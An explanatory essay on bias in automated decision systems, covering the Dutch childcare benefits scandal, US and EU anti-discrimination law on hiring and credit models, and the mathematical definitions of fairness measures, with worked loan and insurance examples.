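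From April 2013 to November 2019, the office used a risk model to decide which new applications and changes its staff should check by hand. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, describes how the model worked. Staff trained it on applications they had judged correct or incorrect, and later examples included applications the model itself had selected. Every month, the model scored each pending application from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and over 90% of scores were below 0.2. The inputs included income, benefit debts, number of children, whether the parent had a partner, the distance between home and childcare, and whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. Lacking Dutch citizenship raised the score. The office had included citizenship because of the Bulgarian fraud and because its staff had found more mistakes in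 applications from non-citizens.

Each month, case workers received the 100 applications with the highest scores but could not see why the model had picked them. A new applicant might then wait months for the first payment. The tax office wrongly reduced the benefit if parents didn't send the documents it asked for, or if it failed to record them properly. Officials applied the law so strictly that a small error could lead to a huge repayment demand. *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (2024) quotes a mother whom the tax office told to repay €125,000.

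Families came under suspicion through investigations of organised fraud as well as through the model. In January 2014, officials requested data on every Ghanaian who had applied for the benefit since the start of 2013. In their own summary, they recorded no link between nationality and abuse.

In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reported in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that the tax office had broken the law by keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, using citizenship in the risk model, and using nationality to look for organised fraud. It classed the last two as discriminatory but did not find enough evidence to call them racial discrimination.

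In 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, fined the finance minister €2.75 million. Its reasoning about the model resembles the weaker complaint about individual treatment. Foreign parents qualified for the benefit if they were living in the country lawfully, but the citizenship input did not distinguish a Swede registered with a Dutch municipality from someone with no right to stay. The office could have used an input that combined nationality with registration and residence permits, which would have been a better indicator of whether a parent was entitled to the money.

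In 2013, the deputy ombudsman questioned the use of citizenship as an input. After hearing the tax office's explanation, the deputy ombudsman concluded that the rules were not discriminatory by design but could be in practice. The only way to find out was to look at the people selected. The office did evaluate the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the results. But the Ministerie van Financiën admitted that it had not given enough thought to the output as a whole until late 2019.

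A disproportionate number of the 1,000 highest childcare scores belonged to people who were not Dutch, had household incomes under €20,000 or had no partner. Part of this may not be due to bias, because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, but the ministry said it could not rule bias out. The office had already removed citizenship from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer improved the predictions.

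A first parliamentary committee reported on the scandal at the end of 2020. A full inquiry followed, and its report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), attributes the scandal to much more than the software. Badly designed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and honest mistakes, and the legislature, the executive and the courts had all failed to protect people. Risk-based checks had singled out certain groups more often and violated their rights to privacy and equal treatment. Agencies hoping to recover money had even looked for fraud where there was none. The committee warned that it could happen again tomorrow. The Dutch government replied that it took these conclusions very much to heart.

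By checking the model's outputs, the office could have learned years earlier that it was subjecting some of its poorest claimants to its harshest procedures, although the law itself would still have needed fixing.

### Are human deciders any better?

Leaving such choices to people would not necessarily remove the bias, because people are biased too. In the Dutch case, the citizenship input itself came partly from the experience of the staff. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A loan officer may not know why he refused someone, or may lie about it. A model can be tested on the same application a thousand times with small changes, which is not possible with a loan officer.

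Kleinberg and colleagues add that these benefits "do not happen automatically" and depend on appropriate requirements. The Dutch investigation suggests that keeping records might be one such requirement. The tax office had kept eight scorecards listing the model's inputs and their weights, which allowed the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens to establish that the model used citizenship from at least March 2016 until October 2018. No comparable record exists of a case worker's hunches. The tax office had no documentation for the years before 2016, though, and an employee had deleted the searches by nationality. In July 2017 the office told the authority that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. A director did not concede until April 2019 that the office's statements had been wrong or incomplete.

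So the case for algorithms holds only if someone keeps the data, each version of the model and a record of its decisions, and if an outsider has the power to demand these and uses it. A biased model may still be better than the officials it replaces, but one can only know this by checking the officials' decisions too.

### When is a check owed?

Not every automated decision needs this much checking. If a music service makes worse recommendations to older listeners, they can skip the song. But a childcare benefit can determine whether a parent is able to keep a job, and the higher the stakes, the harder it is to justify not checking because of the cost.

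It also matters whether the harm can be undone. The state can return money it wrongly took, but it can't give children back the years they spent in poverty. If a delivery robot fails to detect a pedestrian, it may cause an injury that no later software update can undo. When mistakes are irreversible, outputs must be checked before the system is used on people, not just after someone complains.

A person who can contest a decision has some protection even if nobody checks the system's outputs. The Dutch parents had very little. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Toespraak Voorzitter* (2024), a speech by the speaker of the lower house, fighting the system was practically hopeless from the start. Even a good appeals procedure is limited because each person sees only their own case. A mother who wins her appeal gets her benefit back, but discovering that the model selects single parents far more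 often than couples requires access to all the outputs.

Finally, the duty to check outputs depends partly on whether people can go elsewhere. An applicant refused by one lender can try others, unless those lenders use the same model. Parents who need a childcare benefit can apply to only one tax office, so that office has a duty to check its outputs even if each error is small.

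## Which checks does anti-discrimination law require?

The law does not always require organisations to check a system's outputs, even when they have a moral duty to do so. Anti-discrimination laws in the United States and Europe mostly forbid unjustified disadvantage and leave it to organisations to find out whether their systems cause it. A few newer rules require specific tests or documents.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

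The American rules are most developed for employment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat anyone worse "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Such a claim, called disparate treatment, depends on the employer's reasons. An employer that lets a hiring model lower women's scores because they are women is liable even if nobody there dislikes women. An employer that picks postcode as an input to keep Black applicants out is also liable, though a rejected applicant may struggle to prove that purpose.

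A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company reserved its better jobs for people with a high-school diploma or a passing score on standard tests. White employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to meet these requirements, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Court held that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

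Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

1. The applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative practice with less disparate impact.

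Title VII lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A model that combines 300 inputs into a single score may well qualify, so someone it rejects could complete the first step even if they cannot say which input caused the rejection.

At the second step, accuracy helps the employer only if the model predicts something the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, argues that whether a screening device does this is the central question, for a machine-scored CV as much as for a written test. Close agreement with past hiring decisions, like that of the program at St George's, does not meet this standard.

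A developer's experiments matter most at the third step. If a team trains five models that predict job performance about equally well, and one of them rejects far fewer women, a court may ask why the employer used another. Obermeyer and colleagues found such an alternative in healthcare by changing the prediction target. An employer that never compares its models may not know of one, but a plaintiff's expert can look for it.

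### The four-fifths rule

Title VII does not specify how large a disparity has to be to count as adverse impact. In 1978, the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, and the Departments of Labor and Justice adopted a rule of thumb in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. It uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The agencies generally regarded a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact.

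The rule was written for employment, but the invented loan applicants show how it works. The lender approved 56% of group A and 38% of group B, so the impact ratio is 38/56, or 0.68. To reach 0.8, the lender would have to approve 68 more people in group B, bringing its approval rate to 44.8%. Only 60 creditworthy people in group B were refused. If the lender approved all of them too, the ratio would rise to 0.79 and the lender would still fail. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 30% of group B and 60% of group A, which gives a lower ratio of 0.5.

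The agencies therefore treated a failure as a gap large enough to require an explanation, not as proof of discrimination, and the employer could still defend the practice by showing that it was related to the job. A practice could also pass the rule and still be discriminatory. Suppose an employer accepts 98% of men and 90% of women. The impact ratio is 0.92, which passes the rule, but women are five times as likely to be rejected.

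The result also depends on which stage of the process one measures. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, again a ratio of 0.68. The state ultimately promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that these final figures did not excuse the test, because Title VII protects each person the test excluded. An employer that uses software for the first round of screening therefore cannot defend that screening by showing that its final hiring was balanced.

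An employer also cannot fix a bad ratio between groups' selection rates by setting a lower threshold for one group. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so the employer has to change the test for everyone.

### The Justice Department's challenge

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. The office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that almost every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will hire by race to keep their numbers even across groups. On this argument, the government may not pressure private employers to discriminate, just as it may not order them to.

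The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was itself illegal discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact case. The case shows that the pressure to avoid disparate-impact liability can be real, but also that existing law already punishes employers who give in to it too readily. The Court distinguished discarding results from considering, before a test is used, how to design it fairly. A developer who compares models before release is in a safer position than an employer who changes the rules after seeing who succeeded.

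The Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to use disparities to detect hidden intent, which would change each step of a disparate-impact claim, though it does not conclude that this liability must disappear. Applicants would need firm evidence, from the start of the case, that the specific practice caused the disparity. Employers would only need to show that the practice was a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose, and tests and background checks would be presumed job-related. An alternative practice would count only if it were equally effective, including in cost, and a reasonable dispute about that would favour the employer.

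The change would greatly affect hiring models. A model with even a plausible connection to job performance would usually pass the second step. At the third step, an employer could reject a less discriminatory model because it was slightly less accurate or cost more to run. Builders rarely know why a model has learned a particular pattern, so a doctrine aimed at hidden motives would leave much of the bias described so far unaddressed.

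*Griggs* fits this reading poorly, because the Court accepted that the company had no discriminatory intent and ruled against it anyway. The opinion's response is that the risk of intent was serious. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts cast doubt on the lower courts' finding of no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court's reasoning did not depend on them. The Court wrote that Congress had aimed the act at the consequences of employment practices and "not simply the motivation".

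The demand for an "equally effective" alternative is also open to question. Those words are not in Title VII. The opinion adds them in square brackets when it quotes the statute, taking them from *Wards Cove v. Atonio* and an earlier opinion that only four justices joined. In 1991 Congress instructed courts to apply the law on alternative practices as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided.

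Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson published a reply in November. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the doctrine has never required racial proportionality and that the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They add that such opinions bind nobody outside the executive branch. Title VII supports them on proportionality, since it expressly says that it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. One famous case from New Haven does not settle the factual question of whether employers quietly balance their numbers anyway.

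### What an agency can withdraw

Federal agencies were already retreating from disparate impact before the June opinion. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate impact cases, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports. After the opinion, the Office of Personnel Management deleted references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

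The EEOC then approved a final rule rescinding the Guidelines, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), a report by SHRM, an association of personnel managers. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the vote was 2–1 on 8 December 2026 and that the rule withdraws the selection standards, including the four-fifths rule.

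The law firm Ogletree explained in July that the EEOC's plan split the Guidelines into two parts. The EEOC planned to withdraw the part that interprets the law, effective January 2027. The part that requires employers to keep records of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity would go through a separate process that required public comment first. The EEOC stated that withdrawing the first part would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines.

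Congress passed Title VII, so an agency cannot repeal it. The applicant's claim and the employer's defence of business necessity remain, and private plaintiffs can still bring cases. But employers lose an official method for proving that defence. The Guidelines accepted three kinds of evidence. An employer could show that test scores correlate with performance at work, that the test contains a representative sample of the work, or that it measures a trait the work requires. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 essential items of documentation for the first kind alone and called the burden unlawful. Ogletree points out that courts could keep using the same principles, in which case an employer that has thrown away its validation records will have weakened its defence.

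The EEOC also voted 2–1 on 8 December to stop collecting annual figures on the race and sex of large companies' workers, which it had gathered since 1966. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that investigators used the figures to decide which employers to look at first. Andrea Lucas, the chair, said that companies had misused the data to favour some groups and that the agency could still demand figures during an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, replied, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." The agency can subpoena figures once it suspects an employer, but the annual reports were one way it identified which employers to suspect.

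### Mobley v. Workday

Private lawsuits matter more now that the federal agencies have pulled back. The most closely watched began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Mobley is Black and over forty, and he has anxiety and depression. He had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's system and been rejected every time, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after applying.

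Workday replied that it was not the employer. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but allowed the main claims in an amended version to proceed that July. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but held that it could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly given it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. She saw no reason to treat decisions made by software differently from those made by people. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, which left the claim of disparate impact.

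In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged at least forty whom the software had allegedly screened out since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. A hearing on whether the case can be a class action is set for March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

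Age claims rest on a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left out of its June opinion. These claims face a different obstacle, because federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that only employees, not job applicants, can sue for disparate impact under the age law. Those rulings do not bind courts in California.

An employer cannot escape liability by buying its software from a vendor. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) warns that plaintiffs will generally sue the employer that used a tool, not the vendor that built it. If vendors are liable too, the people who choose the training data and the prediction target have a direct reason to check for bias. A case against a vendor can also show whether its model rejects the same applicants at every employer that uses it, because the vendor may be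 the only party with the data to check this.

### City and state rules

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is unusual in requiring a particular calculation. An employer may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces its judgement in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. For a tool that selects or rejects people, the auditor computes selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

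An invented example shows why the combinations matter. Suppose a tool screens 100 people in each of four groups.

| Selected | Men | Women | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40% |
| Group B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 40% |
| Both groups | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The impact ratio is 1.0 by sex and 1.0 by group. But women in group A and men in group B have a selection rate of 30%, compared with 50% for the others, which gives an impact ratio of 0.6.

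When a tool only gives a score and leaves the choice to the employer, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This simple measure can miss a disparity among the top scorers. If half of each group scores above the median, every impact ratio is 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth and nearly all of them are men.

The employer must publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the rates and the impact ratios. It must also disclose how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied, though a future plaintiff could use that figure as evidence. The law does not require checks for age or disability, two of the three grounds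 in Mobley's case.

California has mostly extended its existing law. Regulations in force since October 2025 make clear that its employment discrimination statute applies to automated systems. Employers must keep the related data for four years. They do not have to test for bias, but a court may consider whether they did and how they responded to the results, so an employer that skipped testing will be in a worse position if someone sues. Separate rules from the state's privacy agency require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to give people notice, information about the decision and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. Businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply.

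A broader Colorado act of 2024 required both developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in employment, lending, housing, healthcare and other fields. It relied on risk-management programmes and impact assessments and set no numerical test. The governor asked for changes on the day he signed it, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text therefore shows the approach but is not a reliable statement of present duties. Daily Report describes the overall result for employers in several states as a growing patchwork.

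### Indirect discrimination in Europe

Under the European Union's ban on indirect discrimination, a practice that disadvantages a protected group is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. This necessity test is much stricter than the one the US Justice Department now favors, under which an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational or helpful. The EU's equal treatment directives contain no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so a court decides whether the disadvantage is large enough. EU law forbids racial discrimination in employment, housing, services and social benefits, but its ban on discrimination by age or disability covers mainly employment.

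The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dealt with something close to a postcode proxy in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering, and at eye level elsewhere. The complainant ran a shop in the district and was not Roma. The court held that she could still bring a claim because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. The 200 people in group A whom the postcode model refused for living among group B might make a similar argument if the groups were ethnic.

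A company that cannot explain why its model scores women lower may have to show a European court that the model does not discriminate. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid women less on average than men, and nobody could tell how it had calculated individual pay. The Court of Justice required the employer to show that its pay system did not discriminate.

### SCHUFA and automated decisions

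Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision and demand that a human review it.

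This rule can also apply to a company that only supplies scores. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA argued that the rule did not cover it because the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise an applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency would not have to explain it.

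The ruling stops companies from avoiding responsibility by separating the prediction from the decision. As in Mobley's case, a supplier can be held responsible when its customers do little more than follow its output. Article 22 lets individuals challenge decisions made about them, but it does not require anyone to compare groups. A company can therefore offer every applicant a human review while its model refuses one group far more often than another.

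### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems as high-risk if they are used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, deciding on public benefits, and some police work. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people concerned. They must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs become its next inputs, as happened in the simulations of predictive policing.

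Legislators postponed these duties in 2026, shortly before most of them were due to apply. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring models, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have their own safety rules, including some robots.

Checking for bias often requires information that data protection law restricts. A lender that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity cannot tell whether it refuses one ethnic group more often. The original act therefore let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they had corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments extended this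 permission to more kinds of system, but the use must still be strictly necessary. A company that doesn't have such data still has to find a lawful way to get it.

### Does any law prescribe a fairness measure?

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring a specific fairness check. It prescribes a formula, the impact ratio, but sets no value that a tool must reach. The Uniform Guidelines supplied both a formula and a value, but only as a rule of thumb for enforcement, which the EEOC has voted to withdraw. Title VII refers to disparate impact without defining it. European discrimination law requires a comparison between groups but does not specify the method, and Article 22 of the GDPR requires no such comparison.

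Under the AI Act, providers must document the metrics they use to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, but they choose the metrics. The lender with an impact ratio of 0.68 could therefore accurately report either a large disparity in approvals or no disparity in error rates.

Fixing one fairness measure in law has drawbacks. A measure that suits a hiring tool, which processes every qualified applicant, may not suit a fraud model, which processes only suspicious claims, and a legal threshold gives companies a reason to aim just above it. But if the law leaves the choice open, a company can calculate several measures and publish the most flattering one. A court may eventually reject that choice, but only after someone has sued, obtained the data and paid an expert to calculate the other measures.

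## What can "fair" mean in numbers?

A fairness measure is a formula for comparing a system's outputs or errors across groups or individuals. Whether the lender in the loan table treats its two groups equally depends on the measure.

Most of these formulas use three facts about each applicant. *G* is her group, *Y* is 1 if she would repay and 0 if not, and *D* is 1 if the lender approves her and 0 if not. The bar in P(*D* = 1 ∣ *G* = A) means "among", so the expression is the share of group A that the lender approves. Each measure below requires the quantity in the second column to be the same in both groups.

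| Measure | Quantity | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(*D* = 1 ∣ *G*) | 56% | 38% | No |
| Equal opportunity | P(*D* = 1 ∣ *Y* = 1, *G*) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | P(*D* = 1 ∣ *Y* = 1, *G*) and P(*D* = 1 ∣ *Y* = 0, *G*) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *D* = 1, *G*) | 85.7% | 63.2% | No |

Names for fairness measures vary between papers. For example, *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses "equal opportunity" for equal false positive rates and "statistical parity" for demographic parity.

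### Equal approval rates

Demographic parity means that each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. An applicant from group B might ask for it because she distrusts repayment as the lender's measure of a good outcome. If past discrimination made her neighbours poorer and less able to repay, a measure that compares decisions with repayment builds in the effects of that discrimination. Demographic parity doesn't depend on repayment, so an auditor can also check it without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid.

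Equal approval rates don't take repayment into account. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a lender can accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other and still have equal rates. This can happen without malice if the lender has little data on one group. Suppose the lender keeps its 560 approvals in group A and draws 560 people from group B by lot. Approval rates are equal, but about 392 of the borrowers in group B default, compared with 80 in group A. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe a malicious version, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a group so that it can use their failures to justify excluding the group later.

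If groups repay at different rates, demographic parity also rules out lending to exactly the people who will repay, even for a lender with perfect foresight. Hardt and colleagues count this as a flaw because they think decisions that match the actual outcome can hardly be discriminatory. Someone who blames a group's lower repayment rate on injustice may disagree.

### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed two measures that do take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate to be the same in each group, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan. It addresses the complaint of creditworthy applicants who were refused, but it does not limit how the lender treats people who would not repay. Equal opportunity would still hold if the lender approved 80% of repayers in both groups, but 20% of non-repayers in group A and 60% in group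 B. In that case, 420 people in group B would receive loans they will not repay.

Equalised odds prevents this by also requiring equal false positive rates across groups. Once we know whether someone would repay, knowing her group doesn't help us predict whether she will be approved.

A lender can satisfy either measure without retraining its model. For equal opportunity, it sets a separate threshold for each group so that the true positive rates match. Equalised odds is harder because both error rates have to match, and the lender may need to choose at random between two thresholds for some applicants. It also has to lower the model's performance on one group to match the group for which the model works worse. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive to collect better data on everyone.

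Until the better data arrives, however, the lender may make extra mistakes about group A without helping anyone in group B. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and argues that researchers rarely do the analysis needed to justify it. Two people with the same chance of repaying can also get different answers under separate thresholds. Title VII forbids separate thresholds for race and sex in US hiring.

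### What an approval or a score is worth

Predictive parity requires precision to be the same in each group. If a positive prediction leads to jail or a fraud investigation, people have reason to demand parity when a larger share of the positive predictions about their group is wrong. In lending, the lender is more likely to complain, because it loses money on 37% of its loans to group B and 14% of its loans to group A. Reliable borrowers in group B may also suffer if others learn to give their approvals less weight.

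*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives a stricter version that also compares the people refused. In the loan table, 27% of those refused in group A would have repaid, compared with 10% in group B. A refusal is therefore less reliable in group A, although an approval is more reliable there.

A lender can achieve predictive parity while approving very few people in one group. Suppose it approves only 70 people in group B, of whom 60 repay. Precision is then 85.7% in both groups, although the lender refuses 240 of the 300 creditworthy people in group B. The share of refused applicants who would have repaid is also nearly equal, at 27% in group A and 26% in group B.

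Calibration applies to scores instead of decisions. If *S* is the score, it requires that, for every value *s*,

P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *S* = *s*, *G* = B) = *s*.

If a model is calibrated, 70% of the applicants with a score of 0.7 should repay in each group. The loan table doesn't list scores, so it can't show whether the lender's model is calibrated. Calibration matters to an applicant who suspects that a score of 0.7 understates how likely people in her group are to repay, and to a bank that wants a score to mean the same thing in every group.

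*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that calibration is desirable but only a weak guarantee. Suppose group B has 1,000 people. Of the 400 with steady jobs, 240 would repay a loan, and of the other 600, 60 would. A lender that ignores jobs could give everyone in the group a score of 0.3, which is calibrated because 300 of the 1,000 would repay. But with a threshold of 0.5, the lender refuses the whole group, including the people with steady jobs, who have a 60% chance of repaying. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to entire neighbourhoods regardless of who is applying.

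### The worst-off group

The lender in the loan table makes 200 mistakes about the 1,000 people in each group, an error rate of 20%. Suppose a new model would be wrong about 12% of group A and 18% of group B. It would be more accurate for both groups, but it would fail a rule that requires equal error rates.

Minimax fairness would favour it. This measure looks for the model that makes the highest group error rate as low as possible, or in symbols, the smallest value of

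max over groups *g* of P(*D* ≠ *Y* ∣ *G* = *g*).

According to *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), no group has a higher error rate under the minimax solution than under one that equalises the error rates. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) extends minimax fairness to the next-worst-off group. If another model were wrong about 15% of group A and 18% of group B, the two models would be equally good under minimax fairness alone, but the one with 12% would be better under the extended version.

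Minimax fairness suits people who want fewer mistakes about their own group and gain nothing from more mistakes about others. But it doesn't limit the gap between groups, and a total error rate doesn't show what kind of mistakes the system makes. The new model's 180 mistakes in group B could all be refusals of creditworthy people, which would be 60% of the creditworthy people in that group.

### What group statistics cannot show

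Hardt and colleagues also showed that no measure that uses only the group, the outcome and the score or decision can distinguish between two hypothetical lending cases. In the first, the score combines an applicant's financial record with something like the language she speaks at home, which adds no information about repayment once her group is known. In the second, group membership affects wealth, wealth alone determines the chance of repaying, and the score is the applicant's wealth. Many people would object more strongly to the language-based score.

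The researchers chose the numbers so that groups, scores and repayments have the same statistics in both worlds. Any of the measures above therefore gives the same result for both scores. Telling the scores apart requires assumptions about what the inputs mean or what causes what. Individual and counterfactual fairness both rely on such assumptions.

### Similar people, similar treatment

A refused applicant may care little about averages if the lender approved someone just like her. Dwork and colleagues turned this complaint into a formula. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the lender approves person *x*, and let *d*(*x*, *y*) be a distance between 0 and 1 that says how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. Individual fairness requires, for every pair of people,

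|*p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

Suppose the distance is five times the difference between two people's chances of repaying, up to a maximum of 1. Applicants with chances of 0.79 and 0.81 are then 0.1 apart, so their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. An ordinary threshold of 0.8 breaks this rule because it always refuses the first applicant and always approves the second. The lender would have to randomize some decisions, for example by raising the probability of approval steadily from zero at a 0.7 chance of repaying to 100% at a 0.9 chance.

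Individual fairness also limits the gap in approval rates between similar groups. If the lender can match each member of group A with a member of group B at an average distance of 0.05, the rates can differ by no more than five percentage points.

Treating similar people alike gives weak protection when the groups differ greatly. Dwork and colleagues imagine 100 people, 10 of whom belong to a minority. Nine of the minority and nine of the majority have poor credit, and everyone else has good credit. A lender could satisfy the formula and still show a hostile advertisement to everyone with poor credit, driving away 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority. Refusing everyone would also satisfy the formula.

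The main difficulty is deciding who is similar. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the distance between people one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They want the distance to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that writing it down may be impractical. Each pair of applicants needs a distance, and even 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs.

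*Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) discusses a proposal to have a human arbiter judge how similar two people are, but this leaves the problem of choosing the arbiter. The selectors at St George's would presumably have judged two equally good applicants to be dissimilar if one had a non-European name. Past injustice also makes similarity hard to judge. If a talented student from a poor school has lower marks than one from a rich school, someone has to decide whether the distance between them should reflect their marks or what they could have achieved. Dwork and colleagues allow for adjusting the distance in such cases, and see this as one rationale for affirmative action.

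### What if she had belonged to the other group?

Another applicant might complain that she would have got the loan if she had been white. Kusner and colleagues call a decision counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Let *x* be what the lender knows about her, *g* her actual group, and *D*[A] and *D*[B] the decisions she would have received as a member of A or B. The definition requires

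P(*D*[A] = 1 ∣ *x*, *g*) = P(*D*[B] = 1 ∣ *x*, *g*).

To work out what would have happened, one needs a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer:

race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Suppose people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars would then overcharge people of that race, even if it never records race.

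In an invented example, a driver's taste for red equals her aggression, plus one point if she belongs to this race. The insurer charges $100 for each point of that taste, so a woman of this race with a taste of 3 pays $300.

1. The insurer infers what it cannot see. Her aggression must be 2.
2. It changes her race in the model and leaves her aggression alone.
3. It recalculates what depends on race. Her taste for red falls to 2 and her premium to $200.

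The premium changes, so it is unfair by this definition. If the insurer based the premium on her aggression instead, she would pay $200 either way. But the insurer has to know her race to infer her aggression, so deleting race from its records would prevent this correction.

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance test scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex influence all of these scores and grades. One of their fair models used only the part of the test scores and earlier grades that race and sex did not predict. Its typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that also used race and sex and 0.894 for one that simply left them out. It is unclear how much accuracy the fair model really lost, because the researchers measured error against first-year grades, which they also considered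 biased.

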